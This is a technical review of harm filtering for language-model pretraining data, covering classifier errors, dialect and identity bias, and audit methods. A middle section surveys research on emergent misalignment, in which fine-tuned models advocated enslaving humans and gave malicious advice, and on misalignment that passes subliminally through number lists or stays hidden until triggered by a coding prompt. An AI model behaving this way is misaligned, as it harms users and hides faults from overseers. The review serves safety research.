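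Eleven of the researchers' colleagues at Cohere labelled a sample of pages. They judged 9.43 percent of the pages in the top tenth of scores harmful, compared with 0.66 percent of the rest. The method does find harmful pages, but the lower group is nine times as large. If the samples were representative, a corpus of one million pages would have about 9,430 harmful pages in the top tenth and 5,940 in the rest. Deleting the whole top tenth would still leave 39 percent of the harmful pages, and the researchers deleted far fewer pages than that.

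The method also doesn't distinguish endorsing a harmful claim from discussing it, since a page that rebuts a racist claim still makes the claim more likely to appear. Of the pages in the top tenth, 5.86 percent were rebuttals or neutral discussions. The scoring model read at most the first 384 tokens of each page, so abuse further down had no effect on the score.

### Harm buried in a long page

Even a model that reads the whole text finds a smaller share of the harm as the text gets longer. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found this when they asked the three models to pick out harmful sentences mixed at random with harmless ones in numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models usually found harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning of a list, and explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm. They balanced precision and recall best when about a quarter of the text was harmful, a much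 larger share than in a long page with one harmful paragraph.

Judging the sentences one at a time raised recall but caused many false alarms. Llama 3 found 98 percent of the toxic comments in Jigsaw's data this way, but only 28 percent of the comments it flagged were toxic. Random sentences share no topic or argument, so the results may differ on real pages.

Reading further into a page may not help much by itself. HarmFormer, a classifier from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had a recall of 0.79 when it read 512 tokens of each page and 0.81 when it read 1,024. Most of its misses must have had another cause, or involved harmful text beyond the first 1,024 tokens.

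### Other languages and older text

Classifiers trained on modern English comments do poorly on scanned books and newspapers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), Arnett, Jones and colleagues tried an existing classifier on such text and found that it wrongly flagged passages because of capital letters and words like "fear" and "army". Such classifiers probably also miss harmful text, since old prejudice is often expressed in formal language, as the low scores for *Dred Scott* suggest. Arnett and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

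Arnett and colleagues built Celadon, a classifier for historical text in nine languages. It scores text from 0 to 3 for racial, gender, religious and disability bias and for violence. The labels come from Llama 3.1, which rated about two million passages and was instructed to look for biased claims rather than offensive words. In each category except violence, generally fewer than 5 percent of passages scored above 0. The researchers had people annotate only 15 pieces of text to check the instructions, far too few to estimate how much harm Llama missed.

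*Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a collection of public-domain text filtered with the classifier Celadon, reports that Celadon scores 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama would take 3.4 hours. The paper also warns that Celadon may not work on web text without changes. A developer who mixes old books with forum posts may therefore need a separate classifier for each.

### Harms outside toxicity

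A toxicity filter can miss a page that explains how to commit fraud if the page is written politely. *Towards Safer Pretraining* covers such text by giving each page one of three labels for each of five types of harm. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with the harm. "Topical" pages discuss it without promoting it, like a guide to recovering from an eating disorder. "Toxic" pages promote it or give instructions for it.

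The Microsoft researchers had GPT-4 Omni (GPT-4o) label three million pages. One million came from Common Crawl and the rest from two filtered corpora, C4 and the more recent FineWeb. The table gives the percentage of pages with each label.

| Label | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toxic: misinformation and other ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
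| Toxic: sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: illegal activity | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: self-harm, including extreme dieting | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Toxic: any type | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Topical: any type | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

C4's share of toxic sexual pages is less than a quarter of Common Crawl's, which fits the mostly sexual word list used to filter it. Its share of pages promoting illegal activity is almost the same as Common Crawl's, and its share of misinformation is higher. C4 and FineWeb also went through quality filters, which removed many shopping pages and so raised the share of everything else, including misinformation.

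These percentages depend on the accuracy of GPT-4 Omni's labels. To check them, two experts independently labelled 491 pages. Compared with the experts' labels, the model's had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages, but recall was only 0.61 for hate and violence and 0.57 for ideological harm. Precision could be lower on ordinary web pages, where harmful text is rarer than in the test set.

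HarmFormer is a much smaller model trained on 253,000 of GPT-4 Omni's labels, and it needs little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. Its overall precision for toxic pages was 0.88 and its recall 0.81. For sexual content both figures were around 0.9, but for hate and violence precision was 0.59 and recall 0.44, partly because the model confused news reports of hateful acts with hateful pages.

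GPT-4 Omni also labelled HarmFormer's test pages, so these results measure HarmFormer's agreement with GPT-4 Omni. If GPT-4 Omni finds 79 percent of toxic pages and HarmFormer finds 81 percent of those, HarmFormer finds about 64 percent of all toxic pages, plus any it finds that GPT-4 Omni missed.

The project also includes HAVOC, a test of how models continue harmful or sensitive web text. The researchers took 10,376 snippets, cut each one where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had six base models write the rest. GPT-4 Omni labelled 26.7 percent of the results toxic. After toxic openings the rate was 76 percent, but this is weak evidence about the models because GPT-4 Omni read the opening and the continuation together. After non-toxic openings the rate was about 12 percent, which shows that ordinary base models produce toxic text even without a toxic opening. HAVOC doesn't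 trace that text to particular training pages.

### Stereotypes as statistics

Some harm exists only in the proportions of a corpus, like the shortage of queens in historical text. Suppose 10,000 harmless sentences refer to a nurse with a pronoun, and 9,000 of them use "she". If a model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, its average loss on the pronoun is

−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

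The training loss is lowest when the model gives the more common pronoun a probability of 0.9, so training pushes the model toward the same imbalance as the data. Deleting any one sentence barely changes the 90 percent share, and a developer would have to delete 8,000 harmless sentences to make the pronouns equally common.

Filtering can help when an association comes from openly hateful text. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a social media dataset in which over 93 percent of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic. Deleting the toxic posts from such a corpus would weaken the association, but it would not affect associations that come from text that isn't hateful, such as the association of nurses with women.

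### Traits learned from harmless-looking data

Two discoveries from 2025 suggest that a model can pick up bad behaviour from text that looks harmless. Both involve fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on thousands of coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. A model trained this way advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, according to Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) report in *Follow the Gradient* that models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not behave this way. The code's stated purpose evidently mattered as well as its content.

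Vetter and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the problem of filtering. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice from which the dataset's creators had removed everything that safety classifiers flagged. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 percent of open-ended test questions, compared with less than 0.5 percent for models fine-tuned on good advice.

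The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training, and stopping early usually prevented it with little loss of coding skill. Vetter and colleagues' models were far smaller, so their advice data was probably more potent than insecure code in producing the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) supports this with the finding that the format of the training prompts can change the strength of the effect even when the content stays the same.

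Measurement is also a problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models seemed to recover after a few good examples largely because those examples differed in length. The latest follow-up, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that behaviour can differ considerably even when overall rates are similar. Readers should therefore be careful when comparing percentages from different experiments.

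The second discovery is subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. The student came to prefer the same animal. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment spread in the same way through numbers, code and written reasoning.

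Ordinary prose can transmit a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu used a teacher model that preferred a particular animal to paraphrase unrelated text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by as much as 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) changed between training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training.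 After training, it did so in 50 percent with the original system prompt and 13 percent without it.

But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect while training all of a small model's weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. They also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in the Pythia family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another family. Much of the preference was therefore in the frequencies, as with the nurses and their pronouns.

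### Does this carry over to pretraining?

Fine-tuning gives a pretrained model thousands of similar examples in a row. In a pretraining corpus, such examples would be mixed with an enormous amount of other text, and there is only weak evidence that they would have the same effect.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features linked to misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Ordinary web prose may therefore be fairly safe in this respect, while the synthetic question-and-answer data that developers also use deserves more suspicion.

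Subliminal learning is also much weaker between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues looked at the students whose preference for the target animal rose above that of every comparison student. The median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data. Web text written by many different models would probably transmit even less.

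Diluting harmful training data with harmless data may hide a problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on ordinary tests. The misaligned answers came back when the system prompt was about coding, and they became more frequent as the share of insecure code increased.

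Askin and colleagues varied the pretraining data, using a small model and an artificial language. When they included more "misaligned" examples, later misalignment spread more widely on a hard task. The misaligned answers only followed a different arbitrary rule, so the result is weak evidence about real harmful text.

Filtering the pretraining corpus does not seem to protect a model from harmful fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models, including one whose corpus had been filtered to remove text about misbehaving AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

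### Which misses a smaller unit would fix

Judging smaller pieces helps find harm buried in long pages, provided the classifier can recognise that harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* cut pages into pieces of 500 characters, scored each piece with Perspective and took the highest score for each page. Perspective still missed 49 percent of the toxic pages, while GPT-4 Omni, working from detailed definitions of each harm, missed 21 percent. Perspective was never meant to detect fraud or misinformation, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage, but the result shows that using smaller pieces can't make up for labels that leave out such harms.

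Filters need better labels to catch polite prejudice, harmful text in unfamiliar languages, and harms other than toxicity, whether they score whole documents or smaller pieces. They also need better labels to catch much of the data behind emergent misalignment. A security expert would notice the flaws in that data's code, and a doctor would notice the bad medical advice. A filter that checked whether answers were correct and honest could catch a good deal of this data.

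Neither change would fix the skewed pronouns or the lists of numbers. A developer can find skewed statistics by counting associations across the whole corpus. For subliminal signals, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) suggests looking at gradients, the changes that each example would make to a model's parameters during training. It found that the gradients of such data correlate with the teacher's hidden trait.

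Reddy and colleagues applied a similar idea to insecure code. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers from a misaligned model. An insecure example outscored a secure one 60 percent of the time in one model and 87 percent in another (chance is 50 percent). The scores are useful for ranking suspicious data, but at 60 percent a filter would delete a lot of harmless text. The method also requires examples of the bad behaviour, so the developer has to know what to look for.

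### Auditing the text that remains

To estimate how much harmful text a filter missed, a developer must have people read a random sample of what it kept, because another automatic tool may miss the same text. When *What's In My Big Data?* searched C4 with a list of offensive terms, it found toxicity in only 0.01 percent of documents, because C4's own word list had already removed pages containing such terms. A sentence classifier found toxicity in 5.75 percent of documents, but it detects something different from what a term list does.

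1. Divide the documents below the threshold into groups by language, topic and score. Sample every group at random, taking more from those just below the threshold and from languages the classifier barely learned. Include documents with scores near zero, since polite prejudice often scores low.
2. Have two people who know the language label each document without seeing its score, and then discuss any disagreements. Ask them to mark the harmful passage and name the type of harm, which will show whether a smaller unit or a better label would have caught it.
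3. Estimate the number of harmful documents in each group, and add up the groups. If group h has N documents and the labellers found x harmful ones in a sample of n, the estimate for that group is N × x / n.
4. Calculate an error range. With p = x / n for each group, the 95 percent range for the total is roughly

total ± 1.96 × √(sum over groups of N² p(1 − p) / n)

This formula is unreliable when a sample contains only a few harmful documents, and an exact binomial range is better. If the sample contains none, the upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/n. A clean sample of 300 Polish documents therefore shows only that the share is probably below 1 percent.

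*Towards Safer Pretraining* is a good model for the labelling, but its sample would not work for an audit of the harmful text that a filter leaves in. The researchers had GPT-4 Omni reduce a million pages to about 50,000 that might be harmful, and drew most of their test pages from those. They had checked this screening step on about 200 pages found through search engines, so it could have missed harm that is hard to search for. An audit also has to sample the pages that such a screen judges harmless.

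Ngo and colleagues' figures show how many labels an audit needs. Suppose a filter deletes the top tenth of a million documents and catches 9,430 harmful ones. The developer labels 1,000 of the 900,000 that remain and finds seven harmful. The best estimate is that the filter missed 6,300 harmful documents, which makes its recall (the share of harmful documents it catches) 60 percent. But the 95 percent range for the harmful share of the remaining documents runs from 0.28 to 1.44 percent, so recall could be between 42 and 79 percent. With 10,000 labels and 66 harmful documents, the range for recall narrows to between 56 and 67 percent.

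Labelling mistakes can also distort the count of harmful documents the filter misses. If labellers wrongly marked just 0.5 percent of the harmless documents as harmful, they would add about 4,500 false misses to roughly 6,000 real ones. A third person should therefore recheck every document that the first two call harmful, along with some of those they call harmless.

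## Measuring what the filter wrongly removes

A sample of the pages a filter deleted can be used to estimate how many were harmless, but the average doesn't show whose text was wrongly removed. The filter can remove far more harmless text from some dialects and groups of people than from others, even when its overall error rate is low.

### How harmless text gets a high score

A classifier trained on labelled comments learns which words tend to appear in the toxic ones. Abusive people often name the groups they attack, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" can be more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Suppose a word appears in 0.4 percent of the toxic training comments and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. A simple classifier would multiply the odds that a text is toxic by four whenever it contained the word, so a sentence that would otherwise score 0.03 would score 0.11. This wouldn't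 affect a comment moderator who acts only on scores above 0.7, but a developer who filters a corpus at 0.1 would remove the sentence. Hartmann and colleagues report that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests.

Dialect raises toxicity scores partly because of how annotators label the data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the main studies. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on popular hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when told which dialect they were probably in, so some of the original labels came from people misreading unfamiliar speech. A later study found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black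 language as toxic.

Filters make mistakes on quotations and sexual topics because the labelling instructions often don't cover them. Welbl and colleagues found the instructions for their own raters ambiguous about quoted abuse, neutral reports of crime and educational articles on sexual health. A classifier trained on inconsistent labels relies mostly on the words themselves, which helps explain the high toxicity scores for court opinions that quote racist laws. Word lists are even cruder. The list used for C4 includes "sex", so the filter treats a page about sexually transmitted diseases the same as pornography.

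### What C4's word list deleted

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without its word list and compared the two versions. The list, which was originally used to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions, removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed documents were on average about three times as long as those kept, probably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

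The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were mostly sexual. Others were about medicine, law, religion, gaming or infant care. The remaining 69 percent was not all harmless, because some of it contained hate speech.

The dialect comparison used a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to link vocabulary to ethnic groups. The model assigned each document to the most likely of four varieties of English.

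| Variety of English | Documents removed by the word list | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The 42 percent figure may be too high. The dialect model was built for tweets and relies on vocabulary, so it may have classified some pages as African American English partly because they contained swear words that are also on the list.

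The table's figures imply that documents in African American English would have made up only about 0.11 percent of C4 even without the word list, so the list is also not the main reason the corpus has so few of them. Either the original crawl contained very few or C4's other filters had already removed them. One of those filters drops any page to which a language detector assigns less than a 99 percent probability of being in English. *AboutMe* (2024), which used website authors' descriptions of themselves to study whom filters exclude, found that common language detectors can miss English pages from non-English-speaking regions, especially in Asia.

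For identity terms, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "female", and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal:

association = log [ P(removed | page contains the term) / P(removed) ]

A value of zero means that the list removes pages with the term at the average rate, and with natural logarithms a value of 0.69 means twice that rate. Terms for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had the highest values, well above those for racial and ethnic terms. The ranking doesn't include removal rates, so we don't know what percentage of pages mentioning gay people the list removed.

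They also read 50 deleted documents mentioning "lesbian" and 50 mentioning "gay", and found that 22 percent and 36 percent, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of these deletions were correct by the list's own standard, but the error rates are still high for a subject on which harmless text may be scarce.

T5, a model trained on C4, has no token for "sex" because its developers built its vocabulary from the filtered text. It splits the word into "s" and "ex" instead. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

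### What biased labels do to a model

Counting deleted pages doesn't measure how a model changes. Xu, Pathak and colleagues studied this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They didn't filter its pretraining corpus, but tested four ways of making the model less toxic after pretraining. One was to train it further on harmless comments. The others used toxicity labels to steer its output or to choose the least toxic of several answers.

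They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Under one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. They also compared tweets with versions of the same tweets in African American English. GPT-2's perplexity was initially about three times as high on the African American English versions, and under the strongest setting of another method it was nearly 400 times as high.

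The method with the ratio of 400 distorts a model's probabilities so much that perplexity is a poor guide to how the model writes. The human ratings are easier to interpret. People compared the models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but text quality fell more for prompts in African American English, where the detoxified models often changed the subject.

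Xu and colleagues blame the training labels because all four methods depended on them and did worse on this dialect. A corpus filter that relies on similar labels could have the same effect, but showing that requires training a model on a filtered corpus.

### DeepMind's filtering experiment

Welbl and colleagues did this at DeepMind in 2021. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained the same model on three filtered versions, which left out every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. Each model trained for 300,000 steps.

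To test the models, the researchers had each one continue the text fragments in RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times per fragment. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective, so the figures are much higher than the chance that any single continuation is toxic. It also shows each model's loss on C4 text that scored below 0.1 ("harmless") and on text that scored at least 0.5 ("toxic").

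| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output after harmless openings | Toxic output after toxic openings | Loss on harmless text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering clearly reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. Because the researchers had also used Perspective to choose the training data, they had people rate 300 continuations for each method. The average human ratings followed broadly the same pattern as Perspective's, so the improvement was real. The raters also found that filtering left the models' writing almost as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

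However, Perspective's high scores became less reliable after the strongest interventions, when human raters judged most of the continuations that it scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For example, when the researchers combined the strictest corpus filter with a filter on the model's output, a tasting note for a Belgian-style ale scored 0.90.

The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unfiltered model's flagged continuations, but in 30.2 percent of those from the model with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 34 percent toxic, 32 percent harmless and 34 percent unclear. A developer who kept filtering to lower the score further would increasingly remove harmless mentions of gay people.

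The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 (7 percent) on harmless text and by 0.90 (34 percent) on toxic text. This means the model gave the correct next token about 16 percent less probability on harmless text, as a geometric average, and 59 percent less on toxic text. The increase in loss on toxic text is partly intended, because a model that assigns abuse a lower probability is less likely to write it. But the filtered model also became slightly worse at recognising toxicity.

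The milder filters appear to offer a much better tradeoff. At a threshold of 0.1, toxic output after harmless openings fell by more than half, while the loss on harmless text barely changed. Tightening the threshold to 0.05 caused nearly all the increase in loss on harmless text. It reduced toxic output by only three more percentage points after harmless openings, although by more after toxic ones.

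### Larger losses for some groups

Filtering raised the model's loss more on harmless text about some groups than about others, creating disadvantages that the original model didn't have. Welbl and colleagues measured this with Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted text about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Text about Hispanic Americans originally had the lowest loss of any ethnic group, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering raised it the most.

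The unfiltered model already did worse on African American English, with a loss of 5.53 on tweets in this dialect and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English. Filtering widened the gap. Perspective scored 27.9 percent of the tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of those in white-aligned English.

The same bias affects tests of the finished model. When the researchers used these tweets as prompts, Perspective rated continuations toxic more often after tweets in African American English, both before and after filtering. Human raters saw no clear difference, giving the unfiltered model's continuations average toxicity scores of 0.11 for African American English and 0.10 for white-aligned English, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the strictest filter, these scores fell to 0.02 and 0.04. There were only 100 samples for each dialect and model, but the result suggests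 that the dialect itself raised Perspective's scores. Hartmann and colleagues point out more generally that a developer who filters and tests with the same tool can't see what the filter wrongly removed.

Loss can miss bias too. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter on a model's output that accepts a disapproved text with only a tiny probability ε. For a text of n tokens, the average loss per token rises by at most

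−(ln ε) / n

If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 500 tokens, the increase is at most 0.04. A model could therefore almost never write about actresses, yet its loss on text about them would hardly change. The researchers think similar problems affect corpus filtering, so a small gap in loss doesn't rule out bias, though a large gap is evidence of it.

### Did the smaller corpus cause the damage?

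The strictest filter deleted 78 percent of the documents, and a model trained on less text may be worse whatever that text contains. A direct test would be to delete 78 percent of C4 at random and train the same model on the rest. Welbl and colleagues don't report such a model, but their other results suggest that the smaller dataset explains only part of the damage.

First, the filter at 0.1 deleted 43 percent of the documents but raised the loss on harmless text by only 0.02. Second, the strictest corpus still contained 78 million documents, and training used 76.8 million sequences of text (300,000 steps of 256 sequences each). If a sequence was about as long as a document, the model went through the corpus roughly once. With longer sequences it would have repeated the corpus a few times, but the researchers saw no sign of overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and does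 worse on new text.

They also trained a model with 417 million parameters on unfiltered C4. Its loss was higher than the large model's by 0.25 on harmless text and 0.29 on toxic text, so a generally weaker model is worse at both by about the same amount. The strictest filter instead raised loss by 0.17 on harmless text and 0.90 on toxic text, so most of the damage on toxic text must come from what the filter removed.

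Much of the damage to the model's performance on harmless text probably also comes from the filter removing similar text from the training data. Text counts as "harmless" here if its toxicity score is below 0.1, but the strictest filter removed everything above 0.05. Judging by the shares of documents kept, about 60 percent of the supposedly harmless text scored between those two values, a range in which the model had seen no training documents.

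A smaller corpus may affect rare dialects more than common ones. C4 contains so little African American English that even random deletion could leave too few examples, while plenty of white-aligned English would remain. The wider gap between dialects could therefore come partly from the smaller corpus and partly from Perspective's bias, and this experiment can't separate the two.

### Which people disappear from the text

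DeepMind's experiment covers one classifier and one corpus, while Stranisci and Hardmeier compared several filters on newer web text. They also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about filtering. Early models such as BERT were trained on trusted sources without a harm filter. After researchers criticised web corpora around 2021, several developers published their filters. More recent reports tend to be vague, and the survey lists ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't describe a harm filter. Developers have generally neglected vulnerable groups, but the *Dolma* team tested its toxicity classifier on different dialects of English.

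Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl. They identified the people named in the pages and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people. They then applied seven filters and counted how many mentions of these people each filter would remove. In the table, "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

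| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Word list based on HateBase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| *Dolma*'s hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, threshold 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
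| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible. C4's list, *Dolma*'s classifier and profanity-check fit this conclusion, since they remove mentions of women about two to four times as often as mentions of men from the same region. The pattern is hard to see in Perspective's results, which are nearly identical for Western women, Western men, post-colonial women and post-colonial men. The HateBase list removes slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women.

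The effect on the whole corpus is also small. Women account for about 21.5 percent of the mentions before filtering and 21.2 percent after applying C4's word list. The two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit, raise women's share because they remove proportionally more mentions of men.

The words from C4's list that most often triggered removal were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence named a person, so some of the matches for "dick" were probably the name Dick. One of the five most common matches from the HateBase list was "married to", which must appear in many harmless biographies.

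But some of the imbalance comes from text that many developers would want to remove. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters deleted, but it is not among the top five in the unfiltered text. A perfectly accurate filter for sexual material would also delete more mentions of women than of men.

The amount of harm each filter removed is harder to measure because the researchers had no human labels to check against. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and *Dolma*'s classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that *Dolma*'s classifier flagged, so at least one of the two must be missing many harmful sentences or flagging many harmless ones, unless they define harm very differently.

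The quality filters removed fewer of the sentences flagged by the other filters than deleting the same number of sentences at random would have. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15 percent of all sentences but less than 10 percent of the flagged ones. The one based on OpenWebText removed 45 percent of all sentences but 31 percent of the flagged ones.

The experiment covers only people well known enough to be in the database, and it misses phrases such as "a Muslim woman" or "my gay brother". For the word lists and toxicity classifiers, it also counts individual sentences, whereas a filter that deletes whole pages would have removed more mentions, possibly in different proportions.

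### Could a less biased classifier fix this?

Defenders of filtering can accept all of these findings and blame the classifiers. Welbl and colleagues write that the trade-off is "not necessarily unavoidable" if researchers can build less biased classifiers. There is some reason for optimism, since telling annotators about dialect improved their labels, and explaining the difference between use and mention to language models reduced their mistakes about counterspeech.

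Bias against dialects has also turned up in newer scoring models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. The models matched human preferences 4 percent less often on African American Language than on mainstream white English, and frequently scored the mainstream version of a text higher. Reward models do a different job from toxicity filters, and current ones may be better, but developers shouldn't assume that a more capable model will score dialects fairly.

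A better toxicity classifier also won't help if another filter is removing the text. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, tested whether the scores that *Dolma*'s filters gave to sentences containing each term correlated with how well a small model trained on *Dolma* predicted that term. The toxicity scores had no significant correlation with the model's performance, but the quality scores did. The model tended to be worst at terms in sentences that the filters scored as low quality. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that quality filters may contribute more than toxicity filters to the poor coverage of queer slang.

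### Auditing removals before training

An audit of wrongful removal samples the text that a filter deletes and compares groups, whereas the audit of missed harm described earlier samples the text that the filter keeps. A developer should do the removal audit before training, while it can still put documents back.

1. Run every filter, including those for language and quality, but mark documents instead of deleting them. For each document, record its length, its scores and which filter rejected it. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4's word list only because they had a version of the corpus without it.
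2. Tag the documents by topic, dialect and the groups they mention. The 22 patterns from Dodge and colleagues are a good start for identity terms, and clustering can reveal topics nobody thought to look for. Authors' descriptions of themselves, as in *AboutMe*, show who wrote some of the pages without any guessing from style. Treat each language separately, since Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.
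3. Calculate the removal rate for each group, in both documents and tokens, and divide it by the rate for the whole corpus. Then repeat the comparison within topics. If pages about lesbians have a high removal rate only because many are pornographic, the difference should mostly disappear among news or medical pages.
4. Have people label a random sample of the deleted documents from each group, in the same way as in the audit of missed harm. For dialects, choose readers who speak them. Use their judgements to estimate how much of the group's harmless text the filter removed:

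   wrongful removal rate = harmless documents removed / (harmless documents removed + harmless documents kept)

5. Test the classifier on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name or the dialect they use. Compare the scores at the threshold that the filter will actually use, because a small difference that doesn't matter at 0.7 may decide everything at 0.05.
6. Change the word list, classifier or threshold that causes the largest gaps, and run the audit again. If there is enough computing power, train small models on the filtered corpus and on a random sample of the same size, and compare their losses for each group. This supplies the control missing from DeepMind's experiment.

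The fourth step matters because removal rates alone can mislead. Suppose a filter deletes 1,500 of 10,000 documents in one dialect and 5,000 of 100,000 in another. The removal rates are 15 and 5 percent, a threefold difference. Readers find that 40 percent of the deleted documents in the first dialect were harmless, or 600 documents, compared with 20 percent in the second, or 1,000 documents. If nearly all the kept documents are harmless, the filter has removed about 6.6 percent of the harmless text in the first dialect and 1 percent in the second, a more than sixfold difference.

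If the readers checked 200 deleted documents in the first dialect, the 95 percent range for its wrongful removal rate would be about 5.5 to 7.7 percent. That is precise enough to establish the gap, and two people could probably read the documents in a few days.

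## Deciding whether removing the text makes the model safer

Even a filter with perfect precision and recall might not produce a safer model. Deleting harmful text makes a model less likely to write it, but can also make the model worse at recognising it, and post-training may depend on that recognition. Deletion has clearly worked for some kinds of harm, but several experiments suggest that, for others, a model behaves better if its training data included examples of what it is supposed to avoid.

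### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reported the trade-off in 2023, in a project that trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For the toxicity tests, the researchers deleted every document that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold from a version of C4 made without its word-list filter. The strictest threshold, 0.3, left 61 percent of the data.

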